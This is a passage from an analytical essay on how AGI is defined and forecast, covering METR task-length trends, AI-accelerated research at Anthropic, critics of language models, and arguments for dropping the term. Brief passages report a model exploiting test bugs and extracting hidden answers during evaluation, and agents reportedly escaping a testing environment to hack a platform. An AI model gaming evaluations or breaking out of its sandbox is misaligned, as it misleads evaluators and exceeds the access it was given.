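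A model that passed could not have remembered the answer, because nobody had yet written it down. Passing would also differ from solving a problem that physicists had already posed, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with black holes, because much of Einstein's achievement lay in seeing which assumption to give up. But a failure would be hard to interpret. The surviving text from before 1901 is a small fraction of what developers now use for training, so the model might simply have had too little training data. The test also sets an odd standard for AGI, since nearly every physicist alive in 1905 failed it, and a machine could match an ordinary colleague at everything and still fail. Hassabis can answer that Einstein's mind was a human mind, so AGI should have to match it, but that brings his definition close to what many others call superintelligence.

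Even with this high standard, Hassabis now expects AGI much sooner than he did. In 2025 he said it was five to ten years away. In April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, give or take one, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures. Hassabis brought the far end of his range forward from about 2035 to about 2029 in little more than a year, whereas AGI forecasts have a reputation for staying the same number of years away.

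His reasons are less clear. One, according to 澎湃新闻, is progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. But Isomorphic had not yet tested a drug in people, and software that predicts how proteins bind to other molecules is the kind of narrow system that the word "general" was meant to exclude.

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have said less about what AGI would have to do. Goldman reports that Zuckerberg committed Meta to "building full general intelligence" as a basis for its products. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build AGI and said it might come in 2025 or 2026. According to 程, Musk predicted in 2026 that AI would overtake the smartest human that year or the next.

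### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

None of these men can point to a system that meets his own standard, so they base their predicted dates on how fast models are improving. Anthropic's published case starts with the length of the tasks that models can complete, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models.

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. One task, speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to emptysqua.re. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. With the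 logarithm of that time on the horizontal axis, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, β is how steeply the model's success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h the chance is one half, so the horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It is a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't work for two hours, and usually finishes much faster than the person did.

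"Half the time" is an average across tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's paper of March 2025 found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than threefold a year. Later models improved faster. METR estimated a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023 (95 percent confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks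 that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase every year.

Suppose Astra's horizon was 40 hours when it came out in September 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or about 5.6 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach that length about 20 months after Astra's release.

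| Length of task | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | November 2027 | April 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | December 2029 | May 2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | November 2031 | May 2029 |

The faster column explains why people who follow these figures give dates before 2030. But the table doesn't set a threshold for AGI, so someone has to decide how long a task models must be able to complete. Amodei asked for jobs lasting up to weeks, and in software the best models are already close to that at a 50 percent success rate. To meet his standard, they still need the reliability of a good employee and the same performance in other fields.

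### AI that speeds up AI research

The table assumes a constant doubling time. Many people in the industry expect it to shrink, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Better models would speed up research, which would produce better models sooner.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main measurement, an index that combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates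 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Reasonable alternative analyses put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

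Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that this implied coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, even though coding is only part of the job. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with it.

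Readers can't check the most important part of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR disclosed the removal. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. The outside check therefore corrected the public picture, in this case by raising the estimate of how much AI was speeding up research.

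Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems build their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew the boldest conclusion, that on a "naive extrapolation" RSI might be less than a year away. METR had found no clear bottleneck in the way. Amodei seems to take the possibility seriously. Brinsa reports that in September he named AI building AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

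The 3.6-month doubling time already reflects whatever help AI gave the developers of the recent models behind that figure, so halving it because research is going twice as fast would count that help twice. The doubling time would shorten only if research accelerated further.

### Where the extrapolation can fail

A trend in software may be weak evidence about other work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is a thousandth of the horizon for software, it is ten doublings behind. That is about three years at the fast rate and almost six at the slow one, provided it grows at the same rate as the software horizon.

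AI's recent progress may not extend to tasks that call for judgement. Much of it has come from reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, which works best where a computer can check the answers. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement, so this weakness is also a reason to doubt that AI will soon run AI research. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the whole would go only twice as fast.

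Measurement gets harder as the tasks get longer. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its new set includes longer tasks, but few people will spend months on a test, so METR has to estimate how long some of the work would take. Models also cheat on the tests. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model tested in the same harness. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

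METR prefers an exponential curve because it fits past data better than a straight line does and because progress hasn't slowed yet. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, as METR points out, so the data can't show whether or where progress will level off. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Gains from a new training method can be rapid for several years and then run out unless someone finds another method. Computing power may also become scarce. Hassabis called it the biggest bottleneck in an April interview, where he also said he thought AGI was very likely within five years.

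The line also can't show progress on an ability that the tasks don't require. METR makes its tasks self-contained, so that someone new to the project has a fair chance, and each attempt starts from scratch. A model has to remember what it has already tried within a task, but it never has to use what it learned in earlier tasks. Its horizon could keep doubling for years without continual learning, which Hassabis considers a requirement for AGI.

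## The case that language models lack something essential

Hassabis thinks today's models cannot learn continually, but still expects AGI within a few years. Other researchers see such a gap as a reason to expect AGI to take longer, or to build something other than language models. They disagree about what is missing. The claim that something is missing is hard to refute, because a critic can always name another ability once models acquire the last one. The table below therefore gives a result that would count against each claim, though the critics were not always so precise.

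| Critic | What is missing | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model of the physical world, learned through the senses, and planning that uses it | A system trained mainly on text copes with unfamiliar physical situations as well as a person does |
| Melanie Mitchell | Humanlike understanding behind the test scores | Models keep their scores when someone rewords the questions, and success at one task predicts success at similar ones |
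| Ilya Sutskever | The human ability to generalise | A model learns a new skill from about as much practice as a person needs, or greater scale alone closes the gap |
| Gary Marcus | Explicit symbols, and the reliability they bring | A neural network without them works reliably on problems unlike its training data |
| Andrej Karpathy and Dwarkesh Patel | Lasting learning from experience | An agent improves over months in a job about as much as a new employee does |

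### Models of the physical world

LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he estimates that a four-year-old, who has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, has taken in as much data through the eyes as the biggest language model gets from text. He concludes, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text." In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says he wants a system that learns "intuitive physics" from video, has a lasting memory, and plans its actions using a mental model of how the world works.

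The comparison counts data rather than information. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, whereas text consists of what people thought worth writing down. Blind children also grow up with ordinary intelligence. LeCun says that they get their data through touch, but this suggests that handling things and noticing what happens matter more than the volume of images. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) takes that view in its chapter on robots and other AI with bodies. According to the chapter, an agent that only watches can't learn how to act, and this is as true of video as of text. It adds that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

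Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the standard reply in 2023, when he said that a network trained to predict text well ends up "learning a world model". For example, a model can better predict how a story about a dropped glass continues if it somehow represents that glass breaks. This explains how a model could learn some physics from text, but it doesn't show that text can teach it enough.

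The history of agents provides better evidence. Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, worked there on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages by trying out the keyboard and mouse. It almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which have already learned what web pages are for, and these agents work far better. So learning from text first seems to help agents learn from action, at least on a computer. Using a computer involves very little physics, though, so a model that can fill in a tax return might still be very bad at physical tasks such as cooking.

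LeCun's claim has also become harder to test. Fortune (2025) reported him saying in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Since then, developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning and trained models to use software. If one of these models were AGI, LeCun could fairly say that nobody had "just" scaled up a language model, but he would still have been wrong to think that progress required a fundamentally different design.

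### The quarrel over "general"

LeCun also objects to the concept of general intelligence, which he called "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. The Decoder reports that Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

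Each of them has a point if "general" can mean two things. It can mean able to do any task, and people are not general in that sense. Nobody can recognise a face from a printed list of pixel values, though the list contains the same information as the photograph. It can also mean able to learn an open-ended range of things, including many that evolution never prepared us for, such as chess and calculus. People are general in this second sense, which is close to Goertzel's definition of AGI. LeCun gives a good reason not to treat human ability as the upper limit of intelligence, but little reason to think AGI impossible, because most definitions require only the range that humans have.

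Sutskever had similarly said a few weeks earlier that "a human being is not an AGI", because people know very little when they start a job and have to learn the rest. He imagines a future superintelligence as being like a brilliant 15-year-old who doesn't know medicine or programming but can learn either.

LeCun and Hassabis agreed more about language models. In separate remarks at Davos in January 2026, both doubted that language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it, according to Fortune (2026). Given his later forecasts, he presumably expected someone to develop the missing capabilities quickly.

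### Why high scores may mislead

Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long studied how people and machines form concepts, accepts that models do remarkable things. But in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* she doubts that a high test score means the same for a model as for a person. People who set exams for humans assume that no candidate has memorised a large part of the internet, but a model may have seen the questions before. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A model may also be right for the wrong reason. In 2018 researchers described a neural network that recognised malignant skin lesions well, partly because photographs of them more often included a ruler.

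Some of this evidence is old. GPT-4 is several generations behind, and memorisation can't explain how Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes. The ruler example still matters, because a shortcut like that fails when a lesion is photographed without a ruler, and a higher score on the original photographs wouldn't reveal the problem. Psychologists who study babies and animals use control experiments to catch this sort of mistake, and Mitchell wants AI researchers to use them as routinely.

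Chen and colleagues would say that AGI doesn't have to understand things the way humans do, which answers her objection about the definition. But a score is useful mainly for predicting how a system will do on other tasks, so it matters a good deal if a model that can do advanced mathematics gets a word problem wrong because of an irrelevant remark about small kiwis, as Apple researchers found in 2025.

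Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has proposed an explanation for this unevenness. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models are like the first, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever also suspects that developers choose training tasks with the benchmarks in mind, since they want good scores on release day. If models also generalise badly, they will end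 up better at benchmarks than at nearly everything else.

One objection is that people only seem to learn fast because evolution did most of the work in advance. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but with eyes that have been millions of years in the making. He doesn't accept it for language, mathematics or programming, which are too recent, and where people still learn from far less data than models do. (Language is a doubtful example, as many linguists think people are born prepared for it. Nobody is born prepared for Python.)

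Sutskever concludes that the years from about 2020 to 2025 were an "age of scaling" and that research must now take over. He thinks making models a hundred times bigger would make a difference, but not a transformative one. He also argues that new ideas don't need the largest computers, because the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any experiment. His company has raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, so he has a commercial interest in this being true.

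Events since then give some support to both sides. METR's figures show models improving very fast through 2026, which counts against the view that the existing approach was running out. But METR was also confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, which roughly fits Sutskever's view that ideas now matter more than size. The gap in learning efficiency remains. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would learn and reason much better.

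How much this matters depends on how people use the models. Developers train a model once and then run as many copies as they like, so even very expensive training can pay for itself, though not for a task that only one firm has and that offers only a few dozen examples to learn from.

### Marcus and Astra's notes

A symbolic program stores facts and rules as separate items, such as "this door is locked" and "a key opens a lock", and applies the rule the same way to any door. A neural network spreads what it has learned over billions of numbers, and it may fail on an odd-looking door. For nearly a decade, Marcus has campaigned for systems that combine the two. In AAAI's survey of AI researchers, 61.8 percent of those who answered the question thought that at least half of the techniques would have to be symbolic to reach human-level reasoning.

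On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, published examples of what the model had written while solving them. In one puzzle, Astra used a terse shorthand to record the current level, the direction of a central hub and the length of each mechanism, and it worked out what each control did. ARC Prize called this the most precise symbolic model of a new environment it had seen. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic models of the world, but he denied that success on the puzzles proved AGI.

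Those two judgements are compatible, because a system can have one necessary ingredient and lack others. Whether the notes support Marcus depends on which of two theses he is defending. The first is that a reliable system has to keep track of the world in explicit symbols, wherever they come from. Astra's notes fit this well. The second, bolder thesis is that neural networks won't develop such symbols through training, so engineers have to build in the machinery for them. If Astra learned to take notes in training, it is a counterexample to the bolder thesis. Marcus reasonably complains that outsiders know very little about how the system works, but this also means they can't tell which thesis it supports.

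The notes may also be less new than they look, because words are symbols and reasoning models had been writing out intermediate steps for well over a year. One way to test whether the notes guide Astra's play would be to change the recorded length of a mechanism from one to two in the middle of a game and see whether Astra then plays as though the length were two. If it carried on as before, the notes would be closer to a commentary.

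Marcus calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and says that nobody knows the answer. He expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He is sensibly cautious, and labelled the whole post "VERY tentative". But symbols are supposed to provide robustness, so until we know how robust Astra is, it is too early for Marcus to claim that his theory has been vindicated.

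Goertzel thinks Astra lacks a creative spark. He told Musser that the model only does things he could do himself, but faster. That is disappointing for someone hoping for new science, but it would be high praise under Legg's more modest definition of AGI.

### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) bases the argument of his June essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, on his own attempts to use language models. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking out clips and drafting essays with him. He rated them five out of ten at these short, text-in, text-out tasks, but he was more bothered that their performance didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things over many months, such as what the audience liked.

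Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without practice. No one would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting enough data on each task.

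Models do learn within a session. After Patel rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one became good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Karpathy explained why in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel. He said that a model's parameters hold only a "hazy recollection" of its training, like the memory of a book read a year ago, while the text of the current session is more like working memory.

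Patel quantified the difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 model learned from about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so its parameters have room for about 0.07 bits per token. When the model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. At that rate a million tokens, or several long novels, would take up 320 gigabytes, so a developer can't simply leave the session open forever.

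Karpathy suggested that people seem to turn some of the day's experience into lasting changes in the brain while they sleep. Models have no equivalent process, so each session starts from the same parameters as the one before, and patterns learned in training can override new instructions. When Karpathy wrote a program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot, coding agents kept trying to insert the usual routine for coordinating several chips, although he had deliberately written his own.

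Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to fix all this and make agents as useful as an employee or an intern. He said he based the figure on intuition and some 15 years of watching people make predictions. He also called the problems "tractable" and guessed that the AI of 2035 would still be a giant neural network trained in much the same way, a view closer to Hassabis's than to LeCun's. Agents have already improved on one of the problems he listed. He said that they couldn't use computers, and eleven months later Astra was working directly in ordinary software. That makes a decade look too long, but it isn't evidence of progress on continual learning.

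The most common reply, which Brockman also gave, is that a model doesn't need to change its parameters if it can keep notes. Patel put a version of this to Karpathy, suggesting that a model might learn to write itself useful reminders if developers rewarded it for its results over many sessions. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he thought the model would still start from scratch each time.

Notes can hold whatever someone can put into words, which covers a good deal of office work, including what a client dislikes and why the team rejected an earlier design. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes undid an improvement because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. A better summary would fix that, but no summary would give a model an editor's feel for a good clip if that feel, like playing the saxophone, can't be learned from written instructions.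 So notes are probably enough for some jobs and not for others, and nobody has a good estimate of what share of jobs falls into each group.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in reply to Patel's essay that people and models differ only in degree in how they learn. People learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning does something similar. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that for most useful tasks, something other than a weakness in learning on the job was holding models back. He seems to have been right about software, where METR's time horizons have grown fast without continual learning.

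A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, expected developers to begin with a crude solution, retraining a model every week and later every day on the work it had done. He gave even odds of humanlike learning on the job by the end of 2028. Patel's date was 2032, and his test was an AI video editor that after six months understands his channel and preferences as well as a human editor would. He shortened his forecasts in November 2026, but the test is still a good one.

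In December 2025 Patel also argued that AI companies' practice of training skills into their models one by one would be pointless if a machine that could learn like a human were close (Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company with products to sell this year has reason to train those skills even if it expects them to be obsolete in three years.

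### What the harness can supply

Memory files are one example of a more general reply, that the software around a model can provide what the model lacks. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* describes systems that wrap a language model in planning loops, tools and external memory. Agüera y Arcas makes the same point to Musser, saying that a model doesn't need to be good at adding whole numbers if it can run a calculator.

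This reply is fair if the question is whether an AI *system* is AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems, and a test of an accountant's ability would normally allow a spreadsheet. But anyone who gives this reply concedes the critics' point that a language model is not enough by itself. LeCun and Marcus could therefore be right about language models while Brockman is right about AGI.

Who builds the harness also matters. Astra solved 63 percent of ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99 percent in another. It is reasonable to count a harness as part of the machine if it works for nearly every task, but if engineers have to write a new one for each kind of work, some of the generality comes from them.

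### What researchers told AAAI

Sceptics often cite a survey that AAAI published in March 2025. In it, 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune took this as evidence that most academics in the field sided with LeCun. According to The Decoder, the panel of 24 researchers behind the report also listed what current systems lacked, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events.

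The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 percent answered on reasoning, 36 percent on hype and 31 percent on AI with bodies. The 76 percent is therefore probably a share of fewer than 475 people. If the questions on AGI drew between 31 and 55 percent of respondents, it represents about 110 to 200 people. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype, also warns that the people who answered its questions were self-selected.

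The wording of the question matters more than the numbers. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and respondents may have disagreed about whether it included reasoning models, which were only a few months old. The answer also doesn't imply a date. Sutskever could have given it, and so could anyone who thought AGI needed one more good idea and expected somebody to have it by 2030.

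## The case for dropping the term

Most of the people quoted so far treat "Is this AGI?" as a sensible question and disagree about the answer. Others would rather stop asking it. Altman's dismissals of the term are the best known, but other critics have given different and better reasons for dropping it. Each complaint needs its own answer, because a vague term can still matter and salespeople can abuse a clear one.

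### Nadella's growth test

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, objects to companies declaring that they have reached AGI. In February 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Satya Nadella*, that "self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His own benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent a year. He argued that if intelligence became cheap and plentiful, the industries that used it would become more productive and growth would rise. He put current growth in the developed world at about 2 percent, a rate at which an economy doubles in 35 years, compared with just over seven years at 10 percent.

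A company would find this test very hard to rig. But it tests the economy, and AI is only one of the things that affect an economy. A machine that could do any office job would fail for as long as employers were slow to use it. The bar is also remarkably high. Nadella said he wanted growth like that of the Industrial Revolution, but growth then averaged less than 3 percent a year, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), so steam power would have failed too. (He also mentioned 5 percent for developed countries, after inflation, which steam power would still have missed.)

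Patel asked whether AI would ever automate all cognitive labour, meaning anything people do on a computer. Nadella answered that cognitive labour keeps changing. An agent might take over sorting his email, but then he would have three important drafts to review, and once an agent could review drafts "there will be a third thing". Patel replied that horses can still cross some ground that cars can't, but nobody employs millions of them any more.

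Nadella's answer is effective against a definition based on "all cognitive labour" with no date, but not against one that lists the jobs people did in 2025, because that list doesn't change. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also gave him a business reason to belittle declarations of AGI.

### Effects depend on adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AGI is not a milestone* soon after o3 came out. They said that calling o3 AGI "isn't crazy", but that it would matter little if the label was correct. In their view, companies treat AGI the way the Manhattan Project treated the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it affected the war almost at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to be that easy to recognize or to have such immediate effects.

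Their main reason is that a technology changes the economy only when people use it, and this takes several stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, and the obstacles come from the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Language models | Limits on computing power and data; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
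| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Learning what each trade needs and how its people will check the output |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Training people to use the products |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms; changing laws and customs |

A developer can declare AGI after the first stage, when most of the work remains. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Software engineering is an early test of whether this argument applies to AI. Narayanan observes in a Substack note that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

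Narayanan and Kapoor also think most definitions of AGI wrongly depend on conditions outside the machine. People care about AGI because of its effects, but a definition has to describe the machine itself. OpenAI's charter uses performance in the labour market as its test, and that depends partly on what people allow a system to do. For example, a medical researcher may run large experiments on patients, but nobody should let an AI do so on its own, so no AI could do the whole job, however capable it was. They therefore distinguish capability, which is solving a given task correctly, from power, which is what a system's surroundings let it do. Amodei's description of powerful AI mixes the two by including both proving theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments, which are powers someone has to grant.

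This distinction is useful, but the medical example proves less than they want. Whether a surgeon without a licence *could* operate safely is a fact about the surgeon, even if it is hard to check. People also don't always decide how much power a system gets. Information Age reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

The claim about slow adoption is also disputed. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects don't imply that AI resembles past technologies. Ethan Mollick has suggested that agents might spread faster than earlier inventions if they can navigate human systems without anyone having to integrate them. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, they could point out that no company had released a useful agent for booking travel. Sixteen months later, OpenAI showed Astra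 booking a tennis court. But an agent that can use a booking site still can't change a hospital's rules or retrain its staff, which are the slower parts of adoption.

From the start, they made an exception for recursive self-improvement, which they wrote might bring sudden changes. They added that definitions of AGI don't capture it, and that AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other. The exception has since become more prominent. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that his framework held "unless and until" there was a discontinuity of that kind. He still denied that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his Substack note, he recommends regulating the closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, and considers this a better target than superintelligence or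 the amount of computing power. So he does think one point in AI development is worth watching for, but it is more specific than AGI.

### A poor goal for research

Another objection concerns the goals of AI research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and 14 colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

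Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the most familiar problem with the term the illusion of consensus. People who share a word assume that they share an aim, so they never discuss what the aim should be. The word also harms the science, because a team that hasn't stated what would count as failure can present almost any result as progress. The paper describes researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether it had much to do with the human faculty.

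"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the work that programmers put off even though the delay causes problems later. A team that promises a general system can postpone deciding what the system is for and how to test it. The word "general" itself has at least eight meanings in machine learning, by one count. For example, it can refer to the number of tasks a model handles or to whether the test data were new to the model.

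In a "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal because of money, fashion or luck. Researchers neglected deep learning, the approach behind today's models, for decades while the industry bet on expert systems. It revived partly because chips suited to parallel computation became available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that the pursuit of top benchmark scores and the charter's emphasis on economic value are similar cases. The other two traps they describe are treating political choices as technical ones and leaving most affected people and academic disciplines out of the discussion. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and more people to help choose them.

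This is good advice for someone planning a research programme, but it doesn't bear on whether AGI exists. Whether Astra can do most of a person's cognitive work doesn't depend on whether anyone should have tried to build it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't be objecting only to vagueness, because they accept that "privacy" and "fairness" are contested too, and they regard some of that disagreement as healthy. They also admit that a better account of AGI might avoid the traps.

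They would still give up the word because people hear "intelligence" and "generality" as a promise of help with countless needs, and careful definitions won't change that. Astra's launch partly supports this. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, but OpenAI still advertised Astra's score on ARC Prize's puzzles in the same week its president announced the AGI era.

### The language of selling

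Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, make a harsher case in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that is somehow supposed to bring endless abundance. They think the term is meant to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it, and that its definitions mostly suit the financial interests or ideology of the people offering them.

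Hanna and Bender are most concerned about what happens when people in power believe the promise of AGI. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that nobody should worry about the emissions from AI because AGI would solve climate change. At the White House event that launched Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure, SoftBank chief executive Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon." Hanna and Bender believe such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives had passed as part of a funding bill. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise of AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about how AI affects society.

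A claim can serve the speaker's interests and still be true. Hanna and Bender's argument that AGI is a myth relies on the premise that a chatbot is good at one thing, predicting words. That understates what predicting words involves, and the premise is harder to defend now that models have solved open problems in physics. Their complaint about policy doesn't depend on that premise. Even if AGI is on its way, anyone who offers it as a reason not to worry about emissions should have to explain how it would reduce them, and by when.

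### Jagged AGI

Mollick takes a middle position. In *On Jagged AGI*, written days after o3 came out, he describes giving it one vague request about a mail-order cheese shop. In less than two minutes, it wrote and ranked slogans, researched online, drew up financial and marketing plans, designed a logo and built a trial website. He also gave it a riddle in which a boy arrives at a hospital after a car accident and the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!" Asked how this was possible, o3 insisted that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the answer to a well-known riddle in which the surgeon *can't* operate because the patient is her son. o3 apparently missed the change because the original was so common in its training data.

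Mollick said he didn't know whether o3 was AGI because the term was so poorly defined. He proposed "Jagged AGI" for a system that is superhuman at enough things to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that often only an expert can tell where to trust it.

The jaggedness of models' abilities is a problem for any single AGI threshold. A threshold is most useful when passing it predicts performance on untested tasks. A driving test lasts less than an hour but is a fair guide to how someone will drive on other roads, because in people one skill often predicts similar skills. Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that this doesn't hold for models.

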